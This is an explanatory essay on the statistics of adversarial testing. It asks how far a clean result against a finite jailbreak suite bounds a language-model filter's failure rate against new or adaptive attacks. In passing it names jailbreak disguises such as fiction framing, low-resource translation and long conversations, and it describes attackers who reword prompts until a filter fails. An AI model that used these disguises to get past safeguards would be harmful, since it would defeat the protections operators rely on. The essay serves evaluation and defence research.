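# Does robustness to known attacks predict robustness to new ones?

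## The question and the three cases it covers

Adversarial testing means attacking a system on purpose and counting how often it fails. Developers of spam filters, image classifiers and language models rely on it. Testers write or collect a finite list of attacks, run them and report a score. Many of the attacks the system later faces are not on the list, and a good score may or may not predict how well the system resists them.

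Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter is a smaller program that reads each incoming prompt and blocks those that ask for something forbidden. To test it, the company's testers write 52 forbidden requests and think up ten ways of disguising a request, such as putting it inside a piece of fiction or translating it into a language with few speakers. Every request in every disguise makes 520 prompts, and the filter blocks them all. Then an eleventh disguise turns up. What can the company conclude from its test about how well the filter will block prompts that use the new disguise?

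The failure of ten different ideas seems to be some evidence that the eleventh disguise will fail too, but it plainly doesn't guarantee it. How strong that evidence is depends a great deal on where the eleventh disguise came from, which a result of 0 out of 520 doesn't show.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | An input, or a strategy for producing inputs, meant to make a system fail | One disguised request |
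| Defence | The trained model, filter or other measure whose robustness is under test | The filter |
| Attack generator | The process that produces attacks: a person, a team, an algorithm or a trained adversary | The company's testers |
| Attack family | A group of attacks that share one mechanism or template | The 52 requests in fictional form |
| Attack suite | The finite, fixed list of attacks used in a test | The 520 prompts |
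| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attack makes the system fail | 0 out of 520 |

Attack generators vary widely. Jailbreaks are attacks that get a language model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) lists these generators for them: people writing by hand, optimisation algorithms with access to the model's internals, and a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt.

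The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so one prompt is one attempt. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, and testers often let an attack try several times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version of the formula, in which the tester allows up to K replies per harmful request and counts the attack as successful on that request if any reply is harmful. The result is a fraction of requests, not of replies. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore scores 1% with one try and about 60% with ninety.

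### Three places the eleventh attack can come from

People who trust a test usually assume that future attacks will come from a process similar to the one that produced the attacks in the test, but "similar" can mean three different things.

Suppose the company's testers sit down again the following week. Nobody has told them how the filter did. They have the same habits and the same reading behind them, and they produce one more disguise. This is a fresh draw: a new attack from the same generator, made without regard to the defence. It is the friendliest case for the owner, though the counting needs care even here. The question is about a new disguise, not about a new request in an old one, and the owner has seen only ten disguises. (If the draws were independent, 520 clean results would put the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, and ten would put it only below about 26%.)

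A shifted generator resembles the tested generator but produces particular attacks with different probabilities. For example, the disguise might come from a different team, or from the same testers two years later, when they have read other papers and prefer long conversations to single messages. Much of what they write would still look familiar, but their favourite trick may be one that the original testers would have found once in a thousand attempts.

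Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let L̂(S) be the failure rate that a finite sample shows for attacks of kind S, L(S) the true rate for that kind, and L(T) the true rate for the attacks of kind T that turn up later. Then

L(T) − L̂(S) = [L(T) − L(S)] + [L(S) − L̂(S)]

The bracket on the right is sampling error. For a fresh draw it is all there is, because T and S are the same, and a larger random sample shrinks it. The bracket on the left is the price of the shift, and further testing on S does nothing to reduce it. (In Dai and colleagues' own setting S and T are sets of permitted changes to an image, and the attacker picks the worst change in the set. The fit with a team that merely writes different prompts is loose, but the arithmetic carries over.)

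In the remaining case, someone sends the filter a prompt, sees it blocked, and rewords it until something gets through. This is an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and chooses the attack in response. The eleventh disguise is then the result of a search that stops when the filter fails. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that a new software agent may withstand every attack from earlier evaluations, but real attackers can still probe for its particular weaknesses. For the same reason, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats tests with non-adaptive attacks as only a baseline measure of vulnerability.

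The distinction between a shift and an adaptation predates language models. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper about spam, pointed out that existing learning methods for data that drift over time do not solve the spammer problem, because they do not allow the drift to be a function of the classifier. In the paper's model, the adversary knows the classifier and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a given message past it, so this set changes when the classifier does. The adversary makes the changes if they cost less than the message is worth.

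A practical test is therefore to ask whether the next attack would have been different if the owner had installed a different filter. If not, the generator has at most shifted. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of signals that people embed in images to protect them from misuse, gives an example of each case. Routine compression and resizing would happen with or without such a signal, and they damage it without anyone knowing it is there, whereas people develop procedures for removing the signal only because it exists.

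The test also identifies an adaptive attacker that is easy to misclassify. Suppose a thousand people each post one disguise online without having looked at the filter, and readers try them all and pass on only the ones that work. None of the thousand authors adapted to anything, but the crowd as a whole is an adaptive attacker, because the disguise that reaches the owner next month is the one that beats this particular filter, and a different filter would have made a different disguise popular.

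### Why a list of attacks is not a random sample

A fresh draw of attacks requires a generator that can be sampled again. Most suites have no such generator. Their developers pick attacks because they are striking, are known to have worked before, or are easy to write.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one large suite was built. The suite applies twelve attacks to 264 harmful requests. The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions; MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, invented none of its own. For each attack, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 trial requests against three models and kept the settings with the highest success rates. To choose the requests, the team started with roughly 12,000 existing ones and kept those that at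 least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many systems had answered safely and took the top 75 in each of eleven categories of harm. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each 75, favouring short, direct requests that suited many different attacks.

These choices are sensible for a benchmark that compares systems, but they don't produce a random sample of attacks. Keeping the strongest settings probably makes the suite harder than a typical attack of the same kind. Relying on known attacks probably makes it easier, because the developers of the tested systems can read the same papers and may have trained against the attacks in them. Correcting for either effect would require knowing its size.

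Careful coverage does not solve the problem either. Maple and colleagues work from a taxonomy of seventeen attack mechanisms in eight categories, and include at least one mechanism from every category. This guards against a suite made of twelve versions of the same attack, but it does not establish how probable each category is among future attacks, and the taxonomy omits any mechanism that nobody has catalogued.

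Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates with survival rates in a clinical trial. The trial's survival rate is of interest because it estimates survival in a wider population of patients. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and they ask evaluators to define what it estimates by stating what counts as success, which probability distribution the harmful requests come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. The owner of the filter could perhaps specify a distribution over requests, say from the chatbot's logs. It is much harder to specify a distribution over disguises, including those nobody has thought of, but estimating the filter's robustness to the eleventh disguise requires one.

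The only way to get a real population of attacks is to write a program that generates them at random and sample from them. The statistics then apply fully, but only to the attacks that program generates.

### Average case and worst case

Even once the population is specified, "how robust is the filter?" can mean two things. Average-case robustness is how often a defence holds against attacks drawn at random from some generator. Worst-case robustness is how often it holds against the most damaging attack in some permitted set. If fail(a) is the probability that attack a makes the defence fail, the average-case failure rate is the mean of fail(a), weighted by how often the generator produces each attack, and the worst-case failure rate is the maximum of fail(a) over the set. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus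 that maximum, so a single attack that always works brings it to zero, however rare the attack is.

Measuring the average case and the worst case calls for different methods. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that the mean of a few hundred or a few thousand samples is often enough for the average case, but that nothing comparable exists for the worst case. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, though an attacker who searches for the failure might find it.

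Research on image classifiers often averages over images, using the worst permitted change to each one. The same can be done with prompts, but the result depends on whether the attack family is chosen once for all requests or separately for each. Suppose the filter had let through five of the 52 requests in fictional form, and five others in translation. The best single family would then succeed on 5 of the 52, about 10%. An attacker who could choose the disguise for each request would succeed on 10, about 19%.

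An ordinary user of the chatbot wants to know how often, on average, something gets through in the traffic the filter really receives, including clumsy and copied attacks. An attacker needs only one success, so they ask whether a working attack exists and whether they can find it with the time and money they have. This is a little easier on the defence than the true worst case, since a flaw that nobody can find does no harm. The evaluator has to say something useful to people worried about either, usually from one test suite, so they ask how far results on tested attacks support a claim about untested ones. Answering that for the user requires a defined population, while answering it for someone worried about attackers requires searching for attacks at least as hard as the attackers would.

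### What kind of evidence bears on which case

Random samples from a generator that can keep producing attacks address the fresh draw, and only that.

The usual experiment for a shifted generator is to withhold one attack family from the defence's training and then test on it. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) proposes this for image classifiers, with types of distortion as the families. Researchers can easily run a weaker experiment by mistake. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors, distinguishes altering attacks from families the detector knows from withholding a whole family from training. Only withholding a family tests robustness to new kinds of attack. Even then, the withheld family comes from attacks already on record, so it represents a future one only by analogy. Collections such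 as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns attacks from published papers into code and runs them under the same conditions, let researchers measure directly how much success rates vary from one attack to the next.

Attacks in a held-out family may still adapt to the defence. In OpenAI's tests, an algorithm optimises each distortion to fool the network, but only within a type of distortion that the experimenters fixed beforehand. A real attacker can also change the type. Evidence about that attacker has to come from people or programs that attack the finished defence, see how it responds and revise their attacks, with as few limits on the kind of attack as the real attacker would have. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests held-out fixed attacks and adaptive attacks separately. Public competitions, in which people try to break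 real models and defences, provide the same kind of evidence with human attackers, and CAISI has worked with companies to analyse the data from one. A successful attack shows that the defence can be broken, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on the effort behind it. A mathematical proof would not depend on effort, but Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness for neural networks generally cover only a specific set of examples and changes up to a stated size.

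Records of attacks over months or years come closest to the owner's real situation but are the hardest to interpret. Attackers, their preferred methods and the defences all change over time, so a rise in successful attacks may be a shift, an adaptation or both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the attackers could see of the defence, which the records may not include.

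## What a clean result on sampled attacks establishes

Suppose for now that the company is lucky, and future attacks on its filter will be fresh draws from the generator it used for testing. If the company runs more and more draws from that generator against the filter, the law of large numbers says that the share that succeed will converge to p, the probability that a single new draw succeeds.

The law holds only if the draws are independent, so that the outcome of one attack doesn't change the odds for another. The draws must also all come from one distribution, which must stay the same between the test and when the filter goes into use. And the owner must have finalized the filter before drawing the attacks, because a filter adjusted to block these 520 prompts will do better on them than on new ones.

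Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats language-model tests in general this way, assuming that a test's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The average score on the test then estimates the average over that population. This assumption is convenient but not literally true for exam questions, and it is less plausible for hand-picked attacks. The bounds below therefore apply only to a company whose testers could keep producing attacks in the same way.

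### The zero-failure bound

The law of large numbers is about the long run, and the company has a finite test. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520 this comes to 0.57%, or about one in 174. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. The shortcut is poor for very small samples (at n = 10 it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%).

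The 95% means that a filter with a failure rate above 0.57% would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the filter's failure rate is below 0.57%.

### Prompts, requests or families

The figure of 0.57% assumes 520 independent draws, but the testers put the same 52 requests into each of the ten disguises. If the filter easily recognises a request inside a piece of fiction, it probably recognises it easily in translation too, so the ten prompts built on one request partly repeat each other. Independence would be a reasonable assumption if the testers had written 52 separate requests for each disguise, and if the owner only wanted to know about further prompts in the same ten disguises.

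The company can bound the failure rate on new requests by counting each request as one trial, which fails if the request gets through in any of the ten disguises. It can bound the failure rate on new disguises by counting each disguise as one trial, which fails if any of the 52 requests gets through in that disguise.

| What the owner wants to know about | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
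| New prompts in the ten disguises, if every tested prompt had its own request | 520 | 0.57% |
| New requests in the ten disguises, as actually tested | 52 | 5.6% |
| New disguises from the same testers | 10 | 26% |

The eleventh disguise falls under the last row. Writing another thousand requests for each of the ten disguises would leave the bound at 26%. To get it below 5%, the testers would have to produce 59 families and the filter would have to block all of them.

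The filter blocks every one of these 520 prompts, and that result has no sampling error as long as it is a claim about these prompts only. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a leaderboard, but the owner of a filter usually wants to know its generalized accuracy.

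### Clustering and effective sample size

Counting families is the cautious extreme. It treats 52 prompts in one disguise as if they carried no more information than a single trial, and usually they carry somewhat more. Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965. If a sample consists of groups of m observations, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two observations in the same group, then

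design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the nominal sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For the filter, with 52 prompts in each family (and ignoring the shared requests):

| Correlation r within a family | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rough 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
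| 0.01 | 1.5 | 344 | 0.87% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 52 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound six times as large. The last column is approximate because it puts the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the design effect is a correction to the variance, and recommends modeling the correlated outcomes themselves with a beta-binomial to get a proper interval. Kaur adds that under both methods, any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate, and so less informative.

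In practice, correlation can reduce the effective sample size severalfold. Miller gives an example that resembles the filter's suite. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error of the score was 1.88 times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the design effect was about 3.5 and the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, which leaves an effective sample of roughly 1,000. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, reports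 a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 observations were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

None of these is an attack suite, and the company can't estimate r from its own test either, because the outcomes don't vary if every prompt fails. It would have to use a value from an earlier version of the filter that let some prompts through, or assume a pessimistic one. Having only ten families also makes corrections for clustering less reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the usual advice that these corrections need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

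Published results seldom include enough information to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents included information on correlation.

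### If the attacks are only exchangeable

Ten disguises from the same few people are unlikely to be independent, because those people read the same papers and build on each other's ideas. A weaker condition, exchangeability, still gives a bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random outcomes as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The outcomes can still depend on each other, as they do when someone draws cards from a pack without putting them back.

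If the outcomes of n tested attacks and one future attack are exchangeable, the probability that all the tested attacks fail and the future one succeeds is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 11 for ten tested attacks. This is because exchangeability makes each of the n + 1 attacks equally likely to be the only one that succeeds. No two of these n + 1 events can happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

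Before testing, the chance that ten disguises fail and the eleventh succeeds is at most 1 in 11, but once ten have failed, the eleventh's chance of succeeding can be higher. Suppose exactly eleven disguises exist, one of them beats the filter, and the company tests ten in random order. The outcomes are exchangeable, and the chance that the working disguise comes last is 1 in 11. But if the ten tested disguises have all failed, the eleventh is certain to succeed.

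The bound limits the probability, calculated before anyone has seen the results, of a clean test followed by a failure. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) makes the same point about a related guarantee, in which the probability is taken over all n + 1 variables. If many companies ran tests like this one, at most about one in eleven would pass and then fail on the next attack. But among the companies that passed, the share that then failed could be as high as 100%. Calculating the probability of failure given a clean test requires dividing by the probability of a clean test, which the company doesn't know.

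Given an initial assumption about the failure rate, a Bayesian can calculate the probability that the next attack succeeds. If draws could continue forever and stay exchangeable, a longer clean run never raises that probability. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 was assumed equally likely at the start, the probability after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 12 for the ten disguises. With only ten trials, a different initial assumption would change that number a lot.

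### How tuning uses up a suite

All of this assumes the company finished its filter before it drew the attacks. Suppose an early version let 30 prompts through, and the developers worked on it until it blocked all 520. Then 0 out of 520 is just the score at which they stopped. A filter that blocked only those 520 prompts would get the same score.

Milder forms of reuse have a correction. Suppose the company built M filters before it drew the suite, and installs one that passes. A filter with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of M such filters passes is at most M(1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

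p = 1 − (0.05/M)^(1/n), or roughly (3 + ln M)/n

This is the zero-failure bound with a stricter significance level. (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, prefers the exact formula to the rule of three partly because it allows levels other than 0.05.) With 20 filters, the bound on prompts rises from 0.57% to 1.15%, and the bound on families from 26% to 45%. The bound depends on M only through its logarithm, so choosing among a handful of finished filters loosens it fairly little.

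Revising a filter in response to the results weakens the bound much more. Suppose the developers see the 520 verdicts but not the prompts, and revise the filter once. There are 2^520 possible lists of verdicts, and each could have led to a different revision, so the correction has to use M = 2^520, which gives a bound of about 50%. If the developers can also read the prompts, there is no limit on M and the formula gives no bound. The revised filter may well be better than the old one, but developers need new attacks to find out. Because developers can train against anything public, Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. Even a hidden set gradually becomes less informative if developers keep submitting versions and learning their scores.

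### How rare a failure can a clean test detect?

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, turns the zero-failure calculation round. Instead of asking which failure rates a clean result excludes, it asks how often a model with a given failure rate would produce one. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and it is just (1 − p)^n:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
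| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails one time in a thousand would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure more often than not. To keep the chance of such a pass below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

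Kaur also measures how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs, using the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If "risky" means a failure rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" means 0.05%, a risky model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and an acceptable one 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the risky one a probability of about 44%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and that probability falls to about 7%. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence when the failure is common enough that the test should have found it.

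The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the risky rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If 100,000 independent prompts is the practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

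Kaur uses these calculations to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and existing benchmarks can indeed detect a failure rate of 1 in 100. But one of the supporting comparisons is less persuasive than it looks. Kaur writes that at a rate of 1%, finding no failures on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. By the paper's own formula, though, a single failure at that rate also favours the acceptable model, because the risky one would have failed about five times. At a rate of 0.1%, a single failure favours the risky model instead, and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

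The paper then compares eight published suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items, with these requirements. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time, but none is large enough for a model that fails 0.1% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

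Kaur's audit uses only the number of items in each suite and assumes the failure rates. Two of the eight suites don't measure resistance to attacks. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges all this, and also that the mathematics is elementary. The headline figures treat prompts as independent, so suites with clusters of similar prompts would do worse. The figures also concern failure rates under the suite's own distribution of prompts, which Kaur shows differs from that of ordinary user traffic. These details don't change the broad conclusion that suites of this size can provide some evidence about failure rates of 1% and almost none about rates of 0.01%.

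### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

A company that has trained its filter on every attack it collected can no longer use those attacks to estimate the filter's failure rate. It can still use them to estimate how often the generator will produce a kind of attack that isn't in the collection, because that estimate doesn't depend on the filter.

The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on German ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) defines the estimate as the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. Suppose the company collects 100 attacks at random from some source and sorts them by disguise. Fiction accounts for 40, translation for 30, and two other disguises for 15 and 9. The remaining six attacks each use a disguise that appears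 only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 6/100, so the next attack from the same source has about a 6% chance of using a disguise the company hasn't seen.

The reasoning is that kinds seen only once were unseen until recently. If they make up 6% of the sample, new kinds were still turning up at about that rate. The estimate's average over many samples is within 1/n of the true rate, but a single estimate can be off by more. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the mean squared error is at worst about 0.6/n, which for 100 attacks is a typical error of about 8 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a looser guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 52 percentage points for 100 draws and 5 for 10,000.

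An attack of an unseen kind may fail. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, adapt the estimate to count only "interesting" items, in their case rare events that could bring down a power grid. For the filter, the interesting items would be disguises that get through, and the estimate would be the number of successful disguises seen exactly once, divided by n. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea by estimating the probability of encountering any situation that the data cover too thinly, including those seen only a few times, because one example of a disguise is weak evidence that a system can handle it.

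The method fails on the company's actual suite. The testers wrote 52 prompts for every disguise, so no disguise appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, which only reflects how they designed the test. Counting disguises instead of prompts gives ten disguises, each seen once, and an estimate of 100%. That is closer to the truth, because testers who have never repeated a disguise will probably invent a new one next time. But they were trying not to repeat themselves, so their disguises were not independent draws. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts disguises. If translation into each language counts as a separate disguise, more disguises appear only once and the estimated chance of a new one goes up.

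### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

Kaur's sample sizes grow so quickly because a pass-or-fail result discards information. A prompt that draws a harmful reply one time in a thousand and a prompt that never does will usually both pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

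These small probabilities matter when a model answers many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The few queries with the highest probabilities usually account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues try to predict the highest probability in a deployment much larger than the test.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On the line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p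 for the worst query by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 400,000, so −log p (in base 10) falls from 8 to 5.6, a factor of 0.7. The forecast is then 3.9 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 1 in 8,300, and 2.7 for 100,000 queries, or about 1 in 550.

To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get harmful information from another model. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked those forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which didn't require generating replies.

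When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. So the method is often close and occasionally far off, as one might expect of a line through ten points. It underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of mistake here, 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method.

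In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies repeatedly and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would elicit that information in more than half of its replies.

This method avoids Kaur's limit by using more information per query and by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. The company can't apply it directly to its filter, because the filter gives the same verdict on a prompt every time, so every elicitation probability is 0 or 1. If the filter computes a numerical score before deciding, the company could perhaps extrapolate that score instead, though Jones and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

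The method also requires the test queries and later queries to come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same model, given the same instructions, generated all the queries for a substance. A forecast from 1,000 prompts in the ten known disguises would cover the next 100,000 prompts in those disguises, but it would give no information about an eleventh disguise unless the sampling could already have produced it. Jones and colleagues describe the adversaries in their misuse experiments as non-adaptive. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, and they leave the effect on their forecasts to later work.

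## Why sampled attacks do not bound a chosen attack

The bounds so far apply only to averages. An adaptive attacker needs just one disguise that works, so they have no reason to behave like the average attacker.

Suppose the filter has a weak spot: it lets through one in a thousand of the prompts its testers might write, all of the same kind. Its average failure rate is then 0.1%. It will pass a test of 520 random prompts more often than not, but an attacker who knows the weak spot gets through every time.

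A second chatbot, with no weak spot, might give a harmful reply to each prompt one time in a thousand. Its failure rate would then be 0.1% both on average and on its worst prompt. The first chatbot has the same average, but its failure rate on its worst prompt is 100%, a thousand times as high.

The average does place some limit on individual attacks. Let Q(a) be the probability that the testers' generator produces attack a. The average failure rate is the sum of Q(a) × fail(a) over all attacks, and no single term can be larger than the sum, so

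fail(a) ≤ average failure rate / Q(a)

If the ten disguises are equally common and attacks get through 0.1% of the time on average, no disguise can get through more than 1% of the time. But a disguise that the testers would produce only once in a thousand attempts could get through every time without pushing the average above 0.1%. The attacks that worry the owner most are the ones the testers would hardly ever have thought of.

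Kaur describes an extreme case in which the inputs that cause failures almost never appear in testing but make up almost all inputs in use. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate under another distribution, unless an added assumption links the two distributions.

### Two bounds for a shifted generator

Call the testers' generator Q and the new one P. One possible link is the total variation distance d, the share of probability that would have to move to turn Q into P. Then

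new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

In the worst case, all the probability that moves comes from attacks the filter always blocks and goes to attacks it never blocks.

The other link is the largest probability ratio R, the largest value of P(a)/Q(a) over all attacks. No attack has become more than R times as common, so

new failure rate ≤ R × old failure rate

Here is an invented example, in which a new team writes the same kinds of prompts as the old one but likes long conversations much more:

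| Disguise | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Filter's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 0% |
| Translation | 39% | 30% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Long conversation | 1% | 20% | 20 | 10% |

The old failure rate is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, and the new one is 20% of 10%, or 2%. The share of long conversations rose by 19 percentage points, so d is 19% and the first bound is 0.1% + 19% = 19.1%. The largest ratio of new share to old share is 20, so the second bound is 20 × 0.1% = 2%. This equals the new failure rate because all the failures are in long conversations, the disguise whose share grew by the largest factor.

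The first bound is tighter when the new team uses a trick that the old team would never have used. If 1% of the new prompts use the trick and the rest keep their old proportions, d is 1% and the new failure rate is at most 1.1%. The second bound gives no upper limit here, because the trick's old probability was zero and the ratio is therefore infinite.

Both bounds also hold for an adaptive attacker, but they become useless. The long conversations that work had a combined probability of 0.1% under the old generator. If an attacker sends only those, the distance d is 99.9%, the ratio is 1,000, and both bounds are 100%.

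The owner doesn't know the old failure rate either, only an upper bound on it. With the 0.57% bound from 520 independent clean prompts, a ratio of 20 allows a new failure rate of up to 11%. With the 26% bound for new disguises, a ratio of only 4 allows any failure rate up to 100%.

To calculate d or R, the owner would need to know how probable each attack is under P, but attacks that nobody has invented can't be sampled. Kaur tried the nearest feasible alternative, comparing the wording of two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries to chatbots. On a standard measure of word overlap, prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, against 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic. Kaur acknowledges that they are little evidence about attackers' traffic, and knows of no large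 public collection of such traffic. Even a complete collection would contain no future attacks. Similarity of wording is also a poor substitute for d, since a filter may block one prompt and allow another that differs by a word.

Theorists usually assume that robustness to known attacks predicts robustness to new ones. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who choose among many distributions of inputs, and proves that a learner can cope if a few representative distributions cover the rest. Covering can mean that every other distribution lies within a bounded total variation distance of a representative, or that its probability density at each input is at most the largest of the representatives' densities there. Under the second condition, the failure rate on a new distribution is at most the sum of the rates on the representatives. If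 three teams of testers each had a true success rate below 1%, and together covered a fourth team in this sense, the fourth team's rate would be below 3%, but it is difficult to know whether the three teams do cover the fourth.

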